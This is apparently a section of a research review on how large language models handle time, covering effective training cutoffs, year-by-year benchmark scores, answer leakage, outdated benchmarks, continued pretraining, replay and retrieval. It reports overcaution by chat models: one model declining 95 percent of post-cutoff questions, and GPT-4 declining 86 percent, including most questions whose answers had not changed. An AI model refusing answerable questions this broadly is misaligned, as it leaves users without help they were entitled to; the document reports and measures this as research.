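Large language models lose accuracy when the right answer depends on something that happened or changed after their training. On many tests with dated questions, though, a model's score varies from year to year for other reasons, and sometimes it rises. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier sections, these models usually get only a prompt (a written question or instruction) and no finetuning on the user's task, so the time gap between pretraining and test data matters most.

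### Stated and effective cutoffs

Researchers usually measure the pretraining gap from the developer's stated knowledge cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026) lists August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, July 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2025 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. Many developers don't state a cutoff. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested models from eight providers and found a reported cutoff for only four of them.

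Even a model's stated cutoff date can mislead, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data*. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff, because a model best predicts the version that appeared most often in its training data.

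Three models trained on a public collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023.

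Cheng and colleagues trace the mismatch partly to old pages in new web crawls, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers, so the 2023 version appeared once and older versions many times. The Pile's makers had avoided this by including their Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained on the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

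*New York Times* articles, which don't change every month, showed no such lag, and perplexity on them began to rise at about the date of the last web crawl in the training data. The method shows only which version dominates, so the RedPajama model may well have learned some facts from 2023.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, checked cutoffs by asking models questions instead. A language model extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues hand-picked 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted before the news broke. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average score dropped. For xAI's Grok 4, the score dropped in November 2024, matching xAI's stated cutoff. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it dropped in September 2023, ten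 months before the stated cutoff. Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one almost three years too early.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Its stated cutoff is January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training. That seems doubtful for the earlier drop, because 13 of their 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop in that month. A change in the questions, or in the web text that all developers collect, would explain this better.

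A model's effective cutoff can also be later than its documented one. According to *Re-Search*, an audit put the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025, two months after the date in DeepSeek's documents.

### Scores by year on twelve benchmarks

Thomas and colleagues measured how a fixed model's score changes with the date of the question. They collected 12 benchmarks with dated items, covering subjects such as patents, court citations, software flaws and biomedical abstracts. They tested 13 open models of up to 70 billion parameters on all 12 benchmarks, and tested six of them again with a reasoning mode switched on, for 19 variants in total. On two benchmarks they also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, without web access. No study in this section tests a newer model than these.

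In one task, GPT-5.6 received a paragraph from a scientific paper with its citations blanked out and had to choose the right papers from a list. Both versions did worse on newer papers from 2012 to 2025. In the other task, they answered questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 without seeing the articles, and both did better on newer ones.

Neither trend alone measures outdated knowledge. The news articles all appeared years before GPT-5.6's release in 2026, so the rise doesn't measure its knowledge of events after its training. The rise may occur because the web has more text about recent news than about news from 2007. In the citation task, the model chooses from a list of every work the paper cites. If newer papers cite more works, the model has more wrong options, and its score would fall even if its knowledge were equally good for every year.

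Thomas and colleagues mainly asked how well a benchmark score, which usually pools questions from many years, predicts the score on the next period's questions. The table gives the average error in points, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Prediction for the next period | Error, by year | Error, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
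| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 (a forecasting model) | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest year's score cuts the yearly error by about a third. A straight-line fit does worse than the latest year's score, which suggests that scores drift up and down more than they decline steadily. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the latest month's score had a 45 percent smaller error than the pooled average.

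Pooling results from past years can also lead to the wrong choice of model. In classifying arXiv papers from their titles, choosing the model with the best average over all past years would have selected Llama-3.1-70B for each of 11 test years, but a smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning was the best of the 19 variants in ten of them.

These results are good evidence that the date of a test matters, but they don't show that models lose accuracy because their knowledge is old. As with the fixed classifiers, a yearly trend can also reflect how hard each year's questions are and, for large models, how many of the questions or answers were in the training data. Thomas and colleagues' figures suggest that difficulty is important. After they removed the part of the error that all 19 variants shared, the advantage of the latest month's score over the pooled average shrank from 20 percent to 3 percent.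 Most of that advantage therefore came from changes in error common to every model, as one would expect if some months' questions are harder. They also found that two Gemma 3 models were much better at spotting fake Reddit posts from 2019 than from 2012, although all the posts predate the models' August 2024 cutoff.

### Questions made from the daily news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built Daily Oracle, a benchmark with questions dated before and after models' training cutoffs. They used a language model to turn each day's news articles into questions about what will happen, such as which streaming service will get a certain film by May 2024. They kept 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, dated from January 2020 to December 2024. Questions dated before a model's cutoff test its memory, and later ones test forecasting.

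The average accuracy of eight models on the true/false questions fell over the five years from 64.7 percent to 50.7 percent, which is about chance. On multiple choice, where guessing gives 25 percent, it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 percent. The paper's headline figures of 21.55 and 11.33 percent are these falls as a share of the starting scores.

For the five models with a known cutoff, Dai and colleagues compare the average yearly change before and after that cutoff. The table reports relative changes, in percent.

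| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8 | −12.4 | −6.3 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −4.2 | −18.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.4 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −4.1 |

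Accuracy declines faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, and much faster for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model, and for GPT-4 on multiple choice. But the period after the cutoff is only eight months long for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five for Gemma, so their rates of decline after it are rough estimates. The weaker models had less accuracy to lose, since they had learned less of the earlier news.

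Much of the decline also happened before the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data extended two and a half years past that date. Dai and colleagues suspect that training collections contain a disproportionate amount of text from before then. Harder questions would also lower every model's accuracy at the same time.

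Refusals account for some of the fall in accuracy. Dai and colleagues counted an answer like "I cannot predict the future" as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B, which refused 14 to 28 percent of their questions, fell to 36 percent on true/false questions in 2024, well below chance. Newer chat models refuse far more readily. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of questions about events after its last drop in accuracy. A refusal does a user less harm than a confident wrong answer, but both lower an accuracy score equally.

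Dai and colleagues tested whether current information would restore the lost accuracy. They used a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation, adding to each prompt five news articles found by keyword search among those published before the outcome. Mixtral did better when the search could include more recent articles, but its accuracy dropped again right after the last date the search covered. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its own cutoff than with none. Accuracy still declined over time in every setting.

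When the prompt included the article a question came from, accuracy approached 90 percent, but most models still did somewhat worse on later years. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of language are out of date and that retrieval alone can't fix this. That may be right, but the later questions may also have been harder. Dai and colleagues had switched to newer models to write and filter the questions from the last months of 2024. Separating the two explanations would require testing a newer model on the same articles.

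### Leaked answers

Some of the apparent loss on newer material occurs because scores on older material are too high. If a question's answer was in the training data, a model can score well by recalling it. In forecasting tests, this is called temporal leakage, and the usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can't distinguish leakage from ordinary loss of knowledge. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on prediction-market questions by Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always answering 50 percent gives a loss of 0.25. For each model, they kept only questions settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, so that no answer could be in its training data. Relative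 to the crowd's forecast, four of the five models still did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061.

So leading models can lose accuracy on newer events even when memorised answers haven't inflated their earlier scores. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to models knowing more about the period near their cutoff. But when they scored all five models over the same stretch of dates, the gaps all collapsed together. They take this as support for the stated cutoffs. The gaps may also have depended partly on which questions fell into each model's original period.

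Their general argument starts from the loss that one can observe for questions before the cutoff:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The honest loss is the loss the model would have if it used only information it could legitimately have had. Nobody can observe it for those questions, and it may change over time. If the observed loss is 0.15, the honest loss could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow either range.

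A little recall is enough to distort a score. Suppose a model without any recall would give a 40 percent chance to an event that did happen, for a squared-error loss of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the loss falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the reduction that knowing the answer would give. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the loss.

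Zhang and Stadie get around the problem by comparing each model with one that has a different cutoff and looking for a sudden change at the cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, the share of programming problems solved dropped by 9.0 points at GPT-4o's cutoff and by 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, relative to newer models. They found no significant drop at the other dates they tried. Writing a short program hardly depends on recent news, so leaked problems explain these drops better than outdated knowledge. On forecasting questions, they found a sudden change for only one model, GPT-5.5.

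### The same papers, two kinds of question

Whether a decline appears can depend on the form of the question. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. They tested eight models with cutoffs inside that period. Accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers posted after the cutoff.

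They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. On one set of papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama-3.1-405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their own set of 400 papers, the drops were 0.7 to 2.3 points. The decline on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems.

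Zhang and colleagues attribute this to recall, because an abstract with blanks resembles text the model may have read, whereas a rewritten problem does not. The result suggests that models can still reason about new papers, at least when the problem states everything they need. The small rise after the cutoff suggests that the old and new problems weren't equally hard.

Questions about amended laws come closer to isolating outdated knowledge. *Asking For An Old Friend* uses 312 questions on German statutes, which a language model wrote and legal experts validated. Some answers depend on an amendment that took effect after the tested model's cutoff. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Before January 2025 the objection had to be in writing with a signature, but since then an email has been enough. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did very badly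 on such questions without outside help.

Other questions need the old law. In March 2017 a German police officer generally needed a judge's order for a blood test on a drunk driver, a rule that parliament relaxed that August. On such questions, even ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus often applied the newer rule. Web search made this problem worse, because it tends to return current law, and it helped only inconsistently on other questions. The models did better on every type of question when a program extracted the date of the events and gave them only the provisions valid on that date.

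### When the benchmark is older than the model

A model can also lose points for being up to date. SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) picked out the questions in five popular benchmarks whose answers can change, and looked up the current answers online in July 2025. The last column of the table gives the share of these questions on which GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong.

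| Benchmark | Released | Outdated answers | Current answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 22.1% |

These are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole benchmarks. They are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic lookup was right in only about 90 percent of the cases that annotators checked. The figures hardly support Jiang and colleagues' claim that newer benchmarks are less outdated, since BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart and have the highest and lowest shares. The subject matter of the questions evidently affects the share more than the benchmark's age does.

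Some models lose more accuracy on newer material than others, which can change how they rank. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percent on each of the five benchmarks, about half of GPT-4o-mini's drop on most of them.

Outdated text in the prompt can also make a model revert to an old answer. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the benchmark's answers, but with the passage they matched the benchmark's answers 12.2 points more often than current facts.

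## Can further training on recent text give a large model recent facts?

Further training on recent web text gives a large model some recent facts, but the gains are modest, and part of them may have little to do with the text's date. In the most direct test, Öncel and colleagues updated six open models this way and raised their average score on questions about news from after the models' training cutoffs by 4.3 points out of 100. The date of the text mattered more here than for most of the classifiers, which gained almost nothing from recent text compared with old text.

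The reason is probably the kind of output the test requires. Sports pages from 2024 state that Charles Lee coaches the Charlotte Hornets basketball team, and continued pretraining adjusts the model until it predicts sentences like that one, which contain the answer to a question about who the coach is. Recent tweets likewise contained the hashtags that they helped models to predict. A classifier of political tweets, however, has to produce the author's party, which unlabelled tweets rarely state.

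### Six models updated on newer web text

Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters: two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, three of Meta's Llama 3 models, and Google's Gemma-3-1B. They trained each model on web pages crawled after its knowledge cutoff (August 2024 for Gemma, December 2023 for the others), up to June 2025. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational content, and the standard run used the 6 billion tokens with the highest quality ratings. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of questions that Dai and colleagues generate from daily news, using a version that runs to June 2025.

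The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points, averaged over true/false and multiple-choice questions. The last column covers extra questions that Öncel and colleagues made from pages published after the newest training text.

| Model | Questions from after the cutoff | Questions from before the cutoff | Questions from after the new text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +9 | +6 | +5.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +7 | +4 | +2.8 |
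| OLMo2-1B | +5 | +5 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4 | +2 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1 | −1 | +2.3 |
| Mean | +4.3 | +2.7 | +2.8 |

Five of the six models improved on post-cutoff questions. The smallest changes could be noise, since repeating the training of two models moved their scores by up to 1.5 points. Öncel and colleagues report each model's result at the best of two to nine learning rates, which overstates the gains a little if they chose the rate using the same questions. Even OLMo2-7B, which gained the most, only rose from 50 to 62 on true/false questions, where guessing scores about 50, and from 49 to 53 on multiple choice, where guessing scores about 25.

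In the other two columns, scores rose by 2.7 points on questions from before the cutoff and by 2.8 on questions about pages that appeared too late to be in the training text. So as much as two thirds of the average gain may not come from reading about the events in question. Some of it could be general improvement, and some could be fresher background knowledge, since a model that knows who held an office in June can guess better about July. A control run on pages from before the cutoff, like the controls that Luu and colleagues and Röttger and Pierrehumbert used, would help separate these effects, but the study did not include one.

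The clearest sign that recent content matters comes from Llama-3.2-3B's scores by period. The update added 0.2 points on questions from 2020 to 2023, 2.7 on those from the first half of 2024, 4.9 on those from the second half and 8.4 on those from the first half of 2025. A general improvement would have raised scores about equally in all periods.

Models seem to learn little from a single article and mostly pick up facts that many pages repeat. Only about 1 percent of the Daily Oracle questions come from articles in the training text. When Öncel and colleagues wrote new questions from articles in that text, the gains were about the same. They take this as evidence that the models did not simply memorise pages.

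Models pretrained on more tokens per parameter generally gained less from further training. OLMo2-7B was pretrained on about 555 tokens per parameter and Llama-3.2-1B on about 7,260. But Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the pattern, and with only six models the correlation is not statistically significant.

### Answers gained and answers lost

General ability hardly changed. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen standard benchmarks of common sense, science, arithmetic and other skills stayed within one point of the original. The largest drop on a single benchmark was about six points, for the OLMo2 models on CommonsenseQA.

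An average can stay level while many individual answers change, so Öncel and colleagues also counted how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. On true/false questions from after its cutoff, OLMo2-7B gained 25.3 percent of the questions and lost 13.1 percent. Across 191 such pairs of figures, from different models and settings, the best-fitting line was:

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 percentage points

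Each additional correct answer therefore came with the loss of about 0.6 of an old one. By this formula, a run that gains correct answers on 20 percent of the questions loses them on 14.5 percent, for a net gain of 5.5 points, and a run that gains less than about 6 percent ends up worse than it started. Of the actual runs, 82 percent had a net gain.

The figure of 0.6 probably overstates how much knowledge the models lose. OLMo2-7B can't have known most of the events after its cutoff, so many of the correct answers it lost on those questions must have been lucky guesses that changed when its parameters changed. Some of the correct answers gained must be lucky guesses too. The figures for single models are also uncertain. For OLMo2-7B, the question-by-question count implies that true/false accuracy on pre-cutoff questions rose by 16.7 points, but the accuracy table in the appendix shows a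 rise of 7 points.

### Which settings matter

The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, affects both what a model learns and what it forgets. At very low rates the models learned little, and at high rates they lost about as many correct answers as they gained. Gemma-3-1B, tested at nine rates, did best on news questions at 0.00003, but its average on the general benchmarks kept rising up to 0.0003, the highest rate tested. Öncel and colleagues conclude that the best rate depends on whether one wants current facts or general ability. But most of the benchmark rise came from SciQ and BoolQ, where Gemma started far behind the other models of its size, so the pattern may be peculiar to Gemma.

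The quality of the text mattered more than the amount. Training on 40 billion tokens chosen with a looser quality filter gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma no further gain, and OLMo2-1B gained about two points. Gemma did no better after seven passes over the smaller set than after one. Öncel and colleagues recommend short, repeated updates because scores levelled off within the first third of training in the two models they tracked. Updating Llama-3.2-3B three times in a row, each time on half a year of text, led to almost the same score as one large update, with no extra loss on older questions.

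Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. It worked nearly as well as full training on post-cutoff questions, where Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 48.4 to 54.0 with full training and to 53.4 with LoRA at rank 256. LoRA used less memory than full training but was no faster.

Turning the updated model into a chat model still requires finetuning it on instructions, which might erase the gain. After both were finetuned on the same instruction data, the updated OLMo2-7B still beat the original on post-cutoff questions, with accuracy of 46 versus 44 percent on multiple choice and 57 versus 52 percent on true/false. Öncel and colleagues report an advantage in both formats for Llama-3.1-8B too, but their table shows it only for multiple choice. On true/false questions, the Llama model's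 macro-F1 was 52 without the update and between 43 and 51 with it. Subsequent preference training helped the updated OLMo2-7B and slightly hurt the updated Llama-3.1-8B.

### Old pages in new crawls

The finding that these models forgot little depends on the kind of text they trained on. Most of the URLs in the new crawls had appeared in earlier ones, so the models saw old material again while they trained on new text. Öncel and colleagues defend this as realistic. Outsiders usually can't remove the overlap, because most developers don't publish their pretraining text. Earlier research also found that removing duplicates across crawls lowers the quality of the remaining text.

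That defence is fair for anyone who updates a model on web crawls, but it doesn't apply to a company that trains only on its own new documents, which may repeat little of the old text. The pre-cutoff questions start in 2020, so they don't test whether the models lost facts from before then.

To study forgetting over a longer period, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 114 Common Crawl snapshots in date order, from May 2013 to July 2024. They used 440 billion tokens in total, with 110 billion from the first snapshot and the rest split equally among the later ones. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of data, which took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, or 2.6 times as many. Some of the continued runs used replay, which mixes text from earlier snapshots into each round of training.

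The table shows how far each model's perplexity was above or below that of a reference model trained on text from all the months together. Lower is better.

| Training | Earlier months | The newest month in training | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New month only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new month, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| The same, with a learning rate that falls over the years | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
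| Equal shares of all months so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| New model about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the model predicted the current month's text best but became clearly worse at predicting older text. Replaying old text for half of each round prevented nearly all of that decline and made the model only slightly worse on the current month. Giving every month so far an equal share of the round protected old text slightly better but made the model much worse on the current month, because by the last month less than 1 percent of the round was new text. The half-and-half design matched or beat the series of new models with well under half the computation. That series is fairly easy to match, though, because each model in it can be nearly two years out of date before it is replaced.

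These snapshots also contain re-crawled pages, because Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month. This overlap did not prevent forgetting over eleven years, but it may be enough to do so over the sixteen months that Öncel and colleagues studied. The tests also differ, since perplexity covers every word on a page, including its style and formatting. When Li and colleagues scored only the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages whose facts had not changed, models without replay did about as well as many of those with it, evidently because facts on Wikipedia keep reappearing in later crawls.

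Whether replay helps depends on how fast the subject changes. On answers from a mathematics forum, training on only the new month gave a perplexity 3 percent above the reference, while training on equal shares of new and replayed text gave a perplexity 2.5 percent below it. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the new month alone matched the reference and equal shares were nearly 13 percent worse, because much of the replayed text dated from before the library existed. All these results are perplexities. Li and colleagues found that accuracy tests were too noisy to use at this scale, so the study doesn't show how many more questions a user would get answered correctly.

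### Pretraining in date order

Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so a model trains on pages from different years in random order. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained one 6-billion-parameter model on web snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and another on shuffled snapshots from 2020 to 2024, using 2.5 trillion tokens for each.

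They tested both on KairosQA, which has about 7,000 questions on facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Most of the questions are about sports, awards and public offices. Each question names a year, and most of the wrong options were correct in other years. A model that knows a team's recent coaches but not when each one served would score about 25 percent, the same as guessing among four options.

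The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on those from 2024, even though its training text included that year. Other open models showed a similar decline. The date-ordered model was saved after each year of text, and each saved version did best on facts from the year just before its newest text. The final version scored 38.6 percent on facts from 2024 and 34.1 percent on those from 2018, so it had learned more about recent years but was still wrong most of the time. The two models scored about the same on general benchmarks.

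The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the date-ordered model saw text from 2025, which also reports on 2024. But its earlier versions had the same peak near the end of their own training text, so the extra year can't explain the pattern. Repetition is a likelier explanation. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts dominate a shuffled model because they recur across many crawls. How often a fact appears also mattered for the date-ordered model. When it had to write its own answers about 2024, its F1 was about 40 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 10 to 15 for the less popular half.

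Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to restore the older facts without losing the new ones, and neither worked. Averaging the parameters of the versions saved in different years gave 29.7 percent on 2018 and 23.7 percent on 2025, worse than the final model on both. Mixing text from 2020 into the end of training slightly improved results on older facts but worsened them on newer ones. Replay succeeded in the web-snapshot study, but there Li and colleagues replayed text from all earlier months in every round, whereas Fabre and colleagues replayed one year's text during the last 5 percent of training steps.

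Date order may also make later corrections cheaper. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, pretrained small models on invented biographies, in which people change employers and other details between 2000 and 2024. They then changed one fact at a time, training until the new answer was more probable than the old one. Models pretrained in date order needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps than models pretrained on the same records in random order. The number of steps roughly follows

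N ≈ D / (η × A × G)

where D is how far the new answer's log-probability starts behind the old one's, η is the learning rate, A is a constant fitted to the data, and G is the size of the gradient at the start, which measures how strongly the new fact pulls on the parameters. In one pair of models, date order made D 1.27 times as large and G 2.82 times as large. The formula then predicts 55 percent fewer steps, against 42 percent in the experiment.

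The date-ordered models answered poorly about earlier years. Zhao and Zhu got the benefits of both shuffling and date order by shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in order. However, each invented person appears 1,000 times in their data, while many real facts appear on only a few pages.

### When a model knows the new fact but gives the old one

A model can also hold a recent fact and still answer with an older one, because its training text contains several answers to the same question and the user hasn't specified a year. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers since 2000. They scored a model's answers against the correct answers for a given year by word overlap, using an F1 score from 0 to 100. Meta's LLaMA2-70B has a training cutoff of September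 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

The table gives its scores against the 2022 answers, and against whichever year's answer fits best.

| Treatment of LLaMA2-70B | 2022 answers | Best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt that names 2022 and gives five examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Finetuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Finetuning on the latest answer the model knows | 25.7 | 57.9 |

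The score of 55.9 doesn't prove that the model had learned the current answers, because each test question has about 17 different answers, and naming any past champion would match one of them. The prompt is better evidence, because it changes no parameters and its examples came from different Wikipedia pages than the test questions. The model must therefore already have learned most of the extra answers it gave.

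Zhao and colleagues finetuned the model on 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly for 2022, leaving the year out of the prompt. This taught the model which period to answer from, though it could not have taught it the test answers. Finetuning on answers from random years had no such effect. This is a different use of target-period finetuning, in which a few thousand recent labels change how the model uses text it has already read. Finetuning on 2010 answers also raised the score for that year, to as much as 2.8 times the original.

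Later work suggests that stating a date can help a model recall facts it has learned well, but not those it has hardly learned. Fabre and colleagues ran the same questions on much smaller models, which scored only about 1.5 to 10 without a year in the prompt. Naming the year and giving dated examples helped, but the differences between models were too small for firm conclusions. KairosQA names the year in every question, yet shuffled models still fell almost to chance on 2024.

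### Looking the answer up instead

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds current documents to the prompt when the user asks a question. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) tested how much newer documents help, using 322 questions, nearly half of which had different answers in 2021 than in 2018. It compared T5, which answers from its parameters alone, with a system that searches Wikipedia and takes its answer from the passages it finds. Both were trained on answers from 2018. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

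| System | 2018 answers | 2021 answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5, from memory | 36.0 | 17.4 |
| Search of 2018 Wikipedia | 37.9 | 17.1 |
| Search of 2021 Wikipedia | – | 19.6 |
| T5, with a search of 2021 Wikipedia if the fact has probably changed | – | 20.5 |

Newer documents recovered only 2.5 of the roughly 21 points lost, or about eight questions. One possible reason is that the system had learned the 2018 answers during training and repeated them even when the new passage contradicted them. The combined system answered only three more questions correctly than the system that searched every time, but it used fewer than half as many searches.

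Zhang and Choi mainly argue for estimating how long a fact is likely to stay true and lowering the system's confidence accordingly. For example, the singer of the American anthem at the Super Bowl changes every year, while the world's tallest building may stay the same for ten years. When the system searched 2018 Wikipedia, this adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to 0.24. Switching to 2021 Wikipedia without the adjustment cut it only to 0.37. GPT-4 responded more crudely, declining to answer 86 percent of the questions, including 79 percent of those whose answers had not changed.

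Newer tests with larger models also give mixed results. Retrieved news articles did not stop the decline that Dai and colleagues measured, and web search often returned current German law for questions about an old rule. None of these studies compared retrieval with continued pretraining on the same questions, so they don't show which produces more correct answers about recent events.
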